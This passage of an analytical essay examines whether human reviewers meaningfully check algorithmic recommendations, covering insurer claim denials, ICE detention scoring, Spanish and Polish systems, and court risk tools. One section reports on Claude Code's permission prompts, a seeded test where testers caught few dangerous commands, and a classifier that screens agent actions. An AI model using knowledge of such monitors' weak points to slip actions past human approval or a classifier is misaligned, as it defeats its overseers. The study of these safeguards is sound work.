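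Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they determined who paid and did not stop anyone from receiving care. Muney defended the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna already had the right to refuse.

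A written list treats identical claims identically, and people can argue about it if they know what is on it. But most patients didn't know the list existed, and Cigna expected only 5 percent of them to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. Cigna upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency, although a deficiency is difficult to document without a test. Cigna paid seven months after the test, after an outside reviewer overruled it.

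PxDx is therefore weak evidence that advice drifts into rules over time, but better evidence that an institution can keep a human as the official decision-maker after removing nearly all the work of deciding. Insurance rules in many states required a doctor to review medical denials, and Cigna's denials carried a doctor's signature.

### The lawsuits and the rules

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. Much of their case now depends on whether UnitedHealth followed the process it described. Federal law displaced several of their legal claims, but the judge allowed those based on the insurance contract, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about insurance claims. UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict does not decide coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*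 (2026) left that question for later.

The order, issued in March 2026, required UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about care after hospital. It also allowed the plaintiffs to examine how policies changed after the company began using nH Predict in 2019, but it did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the software's source code or data. The personnel records are probably more useful for understanding how an organisation might turn a prediction into a rule, since the code could show how the software estimated 17 days but not what happened to an employee who asked for 20.

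The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's services and software together, so it is unclear from the increase how much the software's predictions contributed.

The complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the complaint puts the share of patients who appealed at about 0.2 percent. At those rates, patients would challenge 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18. The other 9,980 might include thousands of mistakes or very few. High reversal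 rates are also not unique to this software. Potter reports that patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of the requests for advance approval that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023, and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

The case is not close to trial. In the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved back, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota asked both sides to propose extensions in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit.

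The California case against Cigna is at about the same stage. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty proceed in part, citing Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate medical need. In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class, and the trial was already scheduled for 30 November 2027. A parallel suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

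A federal judge had already applied the principle behind these disputes in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987). The judge held that Medicare patients in nursing homes were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that the federal government could not let its claims contractors refuse therapy under unauthorised blanket rules. Regulations that took effect in January 2024 apply the same principle to algorithms in Medicare Advantage. The Medicare agency told Ross and Herman that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end payment on that prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

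This rule would catch an insurer that let nH Predict cut off payment automatically, but it is less suited to catching a 1 percent target. A clinician can reassess every patient, cite the correct criteria and still favour the projected date because of a performance review next month. An auditor would need the staff targets as well as the patient files to detect that.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

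The insurers' records show what institutions asked of their reviewers, but not how many errors those reviewers caught. Anthropic has published some evidence on that from a very different setting, its coding agent Claude Code, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code pauses before many of those commands to ask permission. Each proposed command is a recommendation that the user can accept with a keystroke.

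Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the prompts asking permission to run a command. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they are clearly able to disagree with it. But users may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and they seldom have a reason to refuse a routine command, so some of the difference between the two rates has nothing to do with attention.

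A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded case, a test case with a known wrong recommendation placed in a reviewer's normal work. Researchers can use seeded cases to measure the error-catch rate directly. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time.

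Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is what we would expect if a run of safe commands teaches people to stop checking, and the test covers more decisions than the spacecraft experiment that found no significant decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. The post doesn't mention whether the researchers randomised when the dangerous command appeared.

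The testers also worked in an environment built for the study. They had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The catch rate on real projects could be higher or lower than 13.6 percent, though it would have to be several times higher before the prompts looked like a dependable safeguard.

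As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had turned their approvals into a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules were narrow, but many allowed any command run through a general-purpose programming language, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

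In Claude Code, the rule came from individual users, who got tired of answering the same question and saved their answer in a settings file. At naviHealth, by contrast, executives wrote the target that staff had to meet. The saved answer in Claude Code also covers commands the user has never seen, so someone who saves it after approving a hundred harmless scripts has in effect approved the next one, whatever it does.

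Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, starting on 14 August 2026. In this mode, a second automated system, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those it rates as too risky. Users who had set a different default kept it, and anyone could switch back. In late October the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

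The company was reporting on its own product and had commercial reasons to prefer fewer interruptions. In the same post, it advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 percent more code changes. The figures on approvals and saved rules come from the company's own usage data, and outsiders would struggle to reproduce them. They support the new system the company was introducing, though they are unflattering to the manual prompts it had built earlier.

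### Is it better to replace the reviewer openly?

These results support the more general argument that if human review catches few errors, an institution may do better to replace it openly than to keep it in name. A nominal reviewer reassures the people affected and makes the system look safer than it is. Removing the reviewer forces the institution to defend the rule itself and gives it a reason to measure how well the rule works.

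In the tester study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent. Testers had approved 800 of those, and they caught only six that the classifier had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943. Adding the person would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 percent, but would have meant dozens or hundreds of interruptions a day.

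But the people in the comparison were answering a long series of prompts, most of them trivial. Users seem far more willing to push back on plans, which come up less often and matter more. A system that asked fewer and better questions might get much better human review, but the study did not test such a system. Anthropic also does not report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the study. The 89 percent is hard to interpret without that figure, because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything.

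It also matters who is harmed by the mistakes. Developers who leave auto mode on chiefly risk their own work or their employer's, and they can turn it off in a moment. A nursing-home patient can't turn off the insurer's software and may not know that it made a projection, and an appeal can take longer than the recovery. The case for auto mode depends largely on consent, which the insurers' patients never gave in any meaningful way.

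Even so, the argument counts against Cigna's version of human review. If the list was sound, the company could have published it, admitted that software applied it and defended each entry. If the law or the patients would not accept that, Cigna could have paid doctors to read the files. By having doctors sign in batches, it avoided both the expense of their judgement and the scrutiny that an open rule would attract. NaviHealth is a harder case, because its case managers did visit patients and argue for extensions, and some evidently kept doing so even though they suffered for it. Replacing them with the projection would have removed a real, if weakened, check, so it would have been better to drop the target.

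Anthropic kept some human review. Claude Code goes back to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It is unclear whether people pay closer attention when the system refers only doubtful cases to them, and the post contains no data on this.

The change also shows how powerful a default is. On one day in August, the company changed how a large number of people supervised their software, a week after explaining the decision in a public post. An institution can change its own decisions just as much by editing a recommendation, which it may not have to tell anyone about.

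## Immigration detention and policing: when editing the software changes the policy

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has changed the recommendations of its detention software many times, mostly without telling the public. When ICE arrests someone it hopes to deport, the software, called the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends whether to detain them while their case continues. ICE has used it since 2012, but its scoring was secret for years. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring from more than 1,700 pages of records. They and their colleagues had obtained these by suing, after the government said it had no relevant records.

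### What went in, what came out and who could disagree

An ICE officer first records whether the person has a "special vulnerability", such as pregnancy or a serious illness. The program then checks ICE's databases to see whether the law requires detention, as it does after certain convictions. Next it calculates two scores. The public-safety score depends mostly on criminal record, with fewer points for older convictions. In the original version, the flight-risk score rose if the person had absconded before and fell if they had a settled address, a lawyer or a spouse who was a US citizen. The officer might have to fill in 178 fields. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), an inspection by the watchdog of ICE's parent department, found that this added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview.

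The program converts each score to low, medium or high and looks up the pair in a grid. The grid originally had four possible outputs: release the person, detain them but let them out if they pay a bond, detain them without bond, or "supervisor to determine", which is not a recommendation.

The officer can agree or object and add comments, but a supervisor makes the decision. Supervisors must type a justification to override a recommendation, but if the program returns "supervisor to determine," they can choose either way without explaining. Some detainees can ask an immigration judge to review the decision, but Evans and Koulish point out that neither the detainee nor the judge sees what the program recommended.

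### How ICE reduced its override rate

Between July 2012 and December 2013, supervisors overrode the program's recommendation in 49,861 of 228,095 cases, or 21.9 percent, by DHS OIG's count. The program made no recommendation in 41,971 of the 228,095 cases. Excluding those, the override rate was about 27 percent.

In 42,957 of the overrides, or 86 percent, the program had recommended detention with the option of bond and the supervisor removed that option. Supervisors did this to two-thirds of everyone the program had marked as eligible for bond.

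ICE looked early on at why supervisors were overriding the program's recommendations. In February 2013, the most common reason was expedited removal, a fast deportation process without a hearing. The program was recommending bond for people in this process, although the law required ICE to detain them. The second most common reason was drink-driving. Some field offices detained everyone with a drink-driving record, while others set a standard bond of $25,000, and supervisors kept overriding the program to follow their local rule.

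By August 2013 the program was automatically recommending detention in expedited removal cases. In January 2014, ICE changed the points, the thresholds and the grid. It told field offices in a memo that it expected a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". In February 2015, ICE changed the program a third time to align it with President Obama's new enforcement priorities. The table shows Evans and Koulish's reconstruction of the recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain and who had no special vulnerability or earlier deportation order.

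| Public-safety risk | Flight risk | 2012–13 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
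| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

Detention without bond applied to none of the nine combinations at first, then to two, and finally to five. The scoring also changed. In 2013, someone whose only offence was a recent conviction for possessing a drug other than marijuana scored 2 points for public safety, and a score of up to 4 counted as low risk. From January 2014, the same conviction scored 4, and the limit for low risk fell to 3. If the person's flight risk was low, the recommendation changed from release to "supervisor to determine". A supervisor who detained that person in December 2013 had to record an override and explain it, but from January the same decision no longer counted as an override.

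The 2014 version was more lenient in some ways. It cut the points for petty theft and illegal re-entry, gave more weight to family ties and recommended release for more people with no criminal record. Overall, though, its recommendations moved closer to what supervisors were already doing.

The override rate fell to 7.6 percent for January to August 2014, and ICE credited its edits. The share of cases left to supervisors without a recommendation, where no override is possible, also fell, from 18.4 to 15.7 percent, so it can't explain the drop. The program's recommendations must have matched supervisors' decisions more often, whether because of the new scoring or because ICE was arresting different people.

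Editing a tool this way can be reasonable. Supervisors were right about expedited removal, and an agency would be foolish to ignore 50,000 objections. ICE also told DHS OIG that it considered some overrides desirable. But in the drink-driving cases, the supervisors' decisions showed only what the local rule was. Evans and Koulish found that the 2014 changes responded to supervisors' habit of detaining people with criminal records, not to evidence that people rated low-risk had committed crimes after release. ICE also did not measure how many of those people absconded. It objected to some of the measures DHS OIG suggested, saying the program was never meant to predict judges' rulings or whether someone could afford a bond. That objection doesn't cover absconding, which a flight-risk score is meant to predict.

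DHS OIG concluded that ICE was checking whether recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make". A program can score perfectly on that measure without adding anything to officers' decisions.

### Did officers move towards the tool as well?

Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, studied 1.4 million assessments made under 19 versions of the program between 2012 and 2016. They measured "dissent", which includes both officers' recorded objections and supervisors' overrides, so their rates are not directly comparable with ICE's.

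Koulish and Calvo's most useful comparisons are within a single version, where the scoring stayed the same. Under version 2.3, officers' dissent fell from 30 percent to a little over 15 percent in the year after the November 2012 election. Koulish and Calvo suggest that officers may have been getting used to the program. If so, they drifted in the same way as the rent fund's first clerk.

The case may be less clear-cut. The program reached most field offices only between November 2012 and January 2013, so the mix of offices changed during that year. ICE also made its fix for expedited removal by August 2013. If it did so without giving the program a new version number, part of the decline would have come from the edit rather than from the officers. Still, the decline is large enough that some real accommodation seems likely.

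Officers can override a tool less often because they defer to it or because managers change it to match officers' decisions, and at ICE both probably happened at once. The override rate falls either way, but the two causes have opposite effects on who makes policy. Deference gives power to the people who write the scoring rules, while rewriting the rules to match officers' decisions turns local habits into national recommendations. An officer in an office that used to offer bond now has to justify offering it.

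Officers' habit of agreeing with the software was also easier to reverse than one would expect from the theory of hardening. Under version 6.3, which ICE used from May 2015, their dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring had not changed. Koulish and Calvo attribute the rise partly to politics. ICE officers had sued the Obama administration in 2012 over enforcement policies they considered too lenient, and their union endorsed Donald Trump on 26 September 2016. In the six weeks surrounding the endorsement, officers dissented from an average of 26 percent of low public-safety ratings. The share was 43.5 percent the day after the endorsement and 53.1 percent the day after that.

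Two days is very short, and in the study's fuller statistical model the effect of the endorsement is barely significant. The longer-term rise is more convincing, although the kinds of people ICE arrested were also changing. Either way, officers who had accepted nearly every recommendation in 2015 were evidently still able to reject them.

Under version 6.3 of the software, officers objected to about 20 percent of low public-safety ratings and under 2 percent of high ones. To find out why, Koulish and Calvo used a decomposition to estimate how much of this 18.6-percentage-point gap came from measured differences between the cases and how much from officers treating similar cases differently. They attributed 8.7 points to measured differences and 9.9 to different treatment, which they call "punitive bias". The 9.9 points could also include the effect of things officers knew about a person that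 the dataset did not record, but the same figure had been only 4.7 under version 2.3.

### When options disappeared from the screen

Officers resisted recommendations to release people. They put up much less resistance when ICE stopped making them.

Bond was the first option that the program stopped recommending. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), a statement for a lawsuit against ICE, analyses about 20,000 decisions from the New York field office, where the program last recommended bond on 13 February 2015. Supervisors could still grant bond, but they did so only 45 times in 2015 and once in 2016, down from 559 times in 2014. The share of people detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015. Some of that rise may reflect whom ICE was arresting, because its priorities had just changed and the number of cases fell by half. But a change in arrests seems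 unlikely to explain the fall from 559 bonds to one.

On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the recommendation to release. Quartz's *US border agents hacked their “risk assessment” system to recommend detention* quotes ICE's explanation that it was aligning the program with an executive order on immigration enforcement. After the change, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. It could still refer a case to a supervisor, though it did so two-thirds less often than before, so Quartz's headline was wrong to claim that it recommended detention every time.

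Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured what happened next across the country by comparing people whom ICE processed just before and just after 5 June, using the date as the cutoff instead of a score. The share released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent.

After the software began recommending detention for people officers would previously have released, officers overrode it only slightly more often. If they had been deciding for themselves, their override rate should have risen much more. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

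This is strong evidence that editing the software changed the decisions, but weaker evidence about which edit mattered, because ICE removed the release option, cut referrals and changed the flight-risk scores at the same time. Hausman could not separate the effects of the new scores from those of the new recommendations. The cut in referrals may have mattered more than the better-publicized removal of the release option. In New York, the program had recommended release in only about 5 percent of cases before June 2017, and officers nationwide had been overriding well over half of such recommendations. Much of the fall in releases therefore probably came from cases that the program used to refer to a supervisor and now marked for detention.

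As with Albright's cutoff in Kentucky, the method also picks up anything else that changed at the same point, such as an instruction from managers that day to release fewer people. The executive order is less of a problem because the president had signed it in January, so a gradual response to it would appear as a slope, not as a jump in June.

The New York figures suggest that pressure from above mattered. In 2016, the office released 47 of the 113 people whom the program rated low-risk on both scores. In 2018, the program made no recommendation for 144 of the 163 such people and left the decision to a supervisor. ICE detained 158 of the 163. Supervisors could rarely have been deferring to a recommendation to detain, because the program made almost none for this group. They may have taken the removal of the "release" recommendation as a sign of what managers wanted, or they may have learned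 that some other way.

In his court statement, Hausman attributes the rise in detention in New York to the edits and emphasises the contrast between detention before and after June 2017. But most of the rise across the whole office came earlier, since it was already detaining 94 percent of people without bond in 2016. The national study is the better guide to the effect of the 2017 change.

ICE officers followed the program's recommendations selectively. They accepted almost every recommendation to detain, far more consistently than judges in bail cases do, but rejected most recommendations to release. They accepted so many detention recommendations partly because the program also recommends detention where the law requires it. But in 2018 the New York office refused release in 1,854 cases where ICE's own records did not mark detention as mandatory, more than half of all the people it detained.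 Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain the pattern, since, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. The 2017 edit also favoured detention, as many officers already did. Nobody has tested whether an edit favouring release would have doubled releases, and the officers' behaviour under Obama gives some reason to doubt it.

The pattern continued from the first Trump administration into Joe Biden's. According to a summary in the trade publication HSToday, a later inspector general's report found that ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the program had recommended detaining in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, or about 3 percent. The inspectors examined 266 of those releases and found that staff had not properly justified 190. Supervisors were supposed to explain every override in writing, but apparently few people checked whether they did.

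### Spain and Poland

Spain's police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports abuse by a partner or former partner will suffer more violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the program assigns a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reported that officers kept the program's rating in 95 percent of cases. Spanish officials gave The New York Times about the same figure in 2024.

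Officers could raise the rating but not lower it. This makes the 95 percent harder to compare with ICE's figures, because an officer who thought a rating was too high was counted as accepting it. The restriction has a good purpose, since it lets officers correct the more dangerous mistake, a rating that is too low, and stops them from reducing a woman's protection on a hunch. But it also means that any useful human judgement can appear only in the other 5 percent of cases, where officers raised the rating.

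Spain's interior ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. Among other changes, it removed the lowest rating, which meant no appreciable risk, so every active case now starts at "low" or above. Like ICE's removal of "release", this took an option away from officers and changed the policy for everyone who would have received it. The Spanish change gave people more protection, and the ministry announced it.

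In Poland, job centres began using a computerised interview in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change a profile if they thought it was wrong. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz for the digital-rights group Panoptykon, reported that clerks did so in about 0.6 percent of cases. The reasons included a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

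The true rate of disagreement may have been higher. Clerks typed in the answers, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could record an answer differently to get it, and the system would log the result as agreement. The same is possible wherever the person who reviews a recommendation also enters the data behind it, as ICE's officers and Spain's police do.

The scheme continued despite the clerks' objections. Poland's human rights commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data the job centres collected for profiling belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished profiling the following year.

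## Courts: why judges often drifted away from risk scores

Courts are the strongest evidence that advice doesn't have to become a rule. American courts had risk scores well before ICE did, yet many judges override the accompanying recommendations more often than they follow them. In one criminal-court study cited in Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy*, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, while ICE officers almost never overrode such recommendations. In Kentucky and Virginia, the recommendations had the most influence when they were new and lost much of it later.

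### What a judge sees, and what it takes to disagree

Most court tools are checklists. An official answers questions about the defendant, adds up the points and compares the total with one or more cutoffs. Scores on Kentucky's bail checklist ran from 0 to 24. Up to 5 points meant a low risk that the defendant would miss court or face a new arrest before trial, 6 to 13 meant moderate risk, and 14 or more meant high risk. Most of the questions were about criminal history, such as an earlier failure to appear.

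Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer, who works for the courts, phoned a judge, described the case and gave the risk level but not the points. The judge set bail in a few minutes, without the defendant present. Until June 2011, the risk level was not tied to any particular decision. Then a new state law required judges to consider the score and made release without money bail the presumption for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but Albright notes that a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

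Virginia uses its tool at sentencing. Since 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor has scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies if the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. The state set the cutoff to pick out the least risky quarter. If a defendant scores below it, the cover sheet has a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", and the judge is supposed to consider diversion, usually probation. Someone facing prison might instead get a shorter term in jail.

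Virginia's judges must give a written reason for sentencing outside the guidelines. The tick brings diversion within the guidelines, but the original jail or prison range stays within them too. A judge can therefore ignore the tick without giving a written reason, unlike ICE's supervisors and the rent fund's clerk.

Wisconsin judges who consider a risk score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The state's Supreme Court set this rule in *State v. Loomis* (2016), after Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its formula secret. The court let judges consider such scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required any presentence report that contains a score to carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret and that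 the score describes groups of similar offenders, not the individual. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in 2017, so these requirements bind only Wisconsin's courts.

The ruling should stop a judge from citing a score as the reason for a sentence. It is less likely to reveal a score's uncited influence, because a judge swayed by a "high risk" label can nearly always find something else in the file to justify the same sentence.

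### Kentucky's presumption

The Kentucky law called for a large change in how judges set bail. About 90 percent of the cases in Albright's data were low or moderate risk, but judges had set no money bail in only 32 percent of cases before the law. To match existing practice, legislators would have had to apply the presumption of no money bail to scores below 4 instead of below 14.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, was the first to study the results, comparing statewide trends before and after the reform (an interrupted time series). Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief for the American Constitution Society, report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the presumption. It actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median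 judge granted release without money bail to 37 percent of these defendants, overruling the presumption about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted it to more than 70 percent, and others to almost none.

Judges changed the terms of release more than who was released. The Intercept (2020) reports that, in the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. Many of those people would presumably have paid bail anyway, which would explain why the overall release rate rose much less. By the start of 2016, more than half of the early gain had disappeared. Stevenson told the Intercept that judges were "going back to their prior ways".

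The later decline is harder to interpret than the initial jump. An interrupted time series has no comparison group, so a change in the kinds of people police arrested could look like a change in judges' behaviour. The scoring method Albright studied was used only until mid-2013, so a comparison that runs to 2016 covers more than one version of the tool.

### The same scores with a new recommendation

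A judge who overrules a presumption two-thirds of the time may still be paying attention to it. Albright measured how much the recommendation itself mattered. Kentucky calculated risk levels the same way before and after June 2011, when the law attached a recommendation to low and moderate levels but not to high ones. High-risk cases could therefore serve as a comparison group, since any other change in the courts that summer should have affected them too.

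Across about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail (release without money bail) among low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. Judges therefore overrode about 54 of every 100 recommendations, instead of the 69 or so they would have overridden if the recommendation had had no effect. It changed more than a fifth of the decisions it could have changed, even though the override rate still looked like widespread defiance. A high override rate can simply mean that the default was far from existing practice.

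The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13, but it was smaller in Albright's separate comparison of cases on either side of the cutoff. Before the reform, lenient bail was 6.1 percentage points more common just below the cutoff than just above it, and afterward it was 13.7 points more common. The risk label changed at the cutoff, and the share of defendants with a prior felony conviction jumped there from around 40 to 60 percent. Both differences existed before and after the reform, so the recommendation seems to account for the 7.6-point increase in the gap.

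But the law also made the scores mandatory, and some judges may not have been hearing the labels before. Albright estimates that judges had already consulted the scores in about 81 percent of cases, and therefore scales the earlier gap up to 6.1 / 0.81, or about 7.5 points, which leaves 6.2 for the recommendation. Even this smaller effect is substantial, because only 16 percent of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail.

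If the recommendation had only passed on information, it should have changed very little, because most judges already had the information. Albright's explanation is blame, which falls on judges for the mistakes people can see, such as releasing someone who then commits a crime. In simplified form, Albright's model has a judge choose lenient bail when

m × B < d × C

where m is the chance that the defendant will miss court or be rearrested, B is the blame the judge would then face, d is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and C is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose d is 0.5, C is 1 and B is 5. The judge grants lenient bail if the chance of trouble is below 10 percent. If the legislature has recommended leniency and will take some of the blame, B might fall to 4, and the limit rises to 12.5 percent. A defendant with a 12 percent chance of trouble now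 goes home without paying, although the judge's prediction is exactly the same.

Albright also gives examples from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City, where the state had restricted bail, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, after a defendant on low bail killed six people, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment.

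The Kentucky results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because it showed them what the legislature wanted, or because agreeing meant they didn't have to give a reason. Either would have produced the same jump in June 2011.

The recommendation also widened a racial gap, even though the rule was the same for everyone. Black defendants gained less from it than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to respond to it. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer judges less political cover in those places.

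### Virginia's ticked box

Virginia's judges also responded to their tool. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that defendants who just qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted only 44 percent of all the defendants the tool recommended for diversion. The strictest judges diverted around 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent.

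This section refers to judges, but prosecutors and court staff also influenced whether risk scores were followed. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, many of which involved a deal, and prosecutors had the risk score while they negotiated. Court staff could also avoid the recommendation by never calculating a score, and these cases would not appear as overrides. Only about 70 percent of defendants who seemed eligible had a score. Incomplete data explain some of the gap, but the state's sentencing commission said that staff were less likely to fill in the form when the prosecutor had already agreed to a sentence.

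Legislators had wanted the tool to reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars, but the incarceration rate for eligible defendants went from 81 to 82 percent. Since defendants with a tick were treated more leniently, those without one must have been treated more harshly. The state had never recommended harsher treatment for them, and the paperwork for diverting them was no harder than before. Judges and prosecutors seem to have read the missing tick as a warning, so an institution that recommends leniency for some people can end up discouraging it for others without meaning to.

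A separate tool for sex offences could only authorise longer sentences. High scores raised the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. Yet after courts adopted it, people convicted of rape became about 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac think that low scores let judges be lenient with less risk of blame. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whom political attack ads made notorious in the 1980s, and several judges suggested the same explanation to them. The drop in sentences is some of the better evidence for the blame theory, because the tool gave no probability of reoffending that could have taught judges that the average defendant was safer than they thought.

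The nonviolent tool's influence did not last. Stevenson and Doleac repeated their comparison at the cutoff for overlapping two-year periods. The gap in sentences was largest in the first period, fiscal years 2003 and 2004, and was already smaller in 2004 and 2005. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who were diverted also fell, from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017.

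Both measures have limits. A two-year sample may be too small to detect a modest effect, and the people coming before the courts may have changed over 15 years. The state also raised the cutoff by three points in July 2004, which extended the recommendation to a few somewhat riskier defendants. But both measures show the opposite of what the rent fund would have shown.

These figures come from the 2019 draft. The abstract of the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), still reports that judges responded to the tool and departed from it in systematic ways, with no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. It no longer mentions that use of the tool declined, so that finding deserves less confidence.

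### Why the influence faded

The need to win elections or reappointment may be one reason judges drifted away from risk scores. Kentucky elects its judges, and Virginia's need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. In their brief, Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and two successive governors supported bail reform. Jail populations there fell sharply after the state introduced a risk tool. However, New Jersey changed much of its bail system at the same time, so the tool and the method of appointment can't account for all of the drop.

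Fear of voters explains why judges would resist a recommendation to release people, but it doesn't explain as well why they would follow it at first and then stop, because they faced the same voters in 2011 as in 2015. One possible explanation, based on the blame model, is that a new law may protect judges from blame while everyone remembers that the legislature passed it, but a few years later the public may blame only the judge. In the example above, B would climb from 4 back towards 5. Nobody has tested this directly in either state.

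Judges' freedom from supervisors, which Hausman emphasises, probably accounts for much of the difference between courts and ICE. But independence only allows judges to disagree with a risk score, and they still need a reason to do so. People with less independence also override risk tools. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) found that personal, professional and organisational pressures led pretrial officers to override recommendations. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) also connects judges' use of risk scores in pretrial hearings with institutional tensions.

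In Virginia, one reason was that judges wanted something different from what the tool measured. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more adult incarcerations added nine. Young people do reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence. They were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. But this conflict existed from the start, so it explains low agreement with the tool more easily than a decline in agreement, unless judges took a while to notice how heavily the score counted age.

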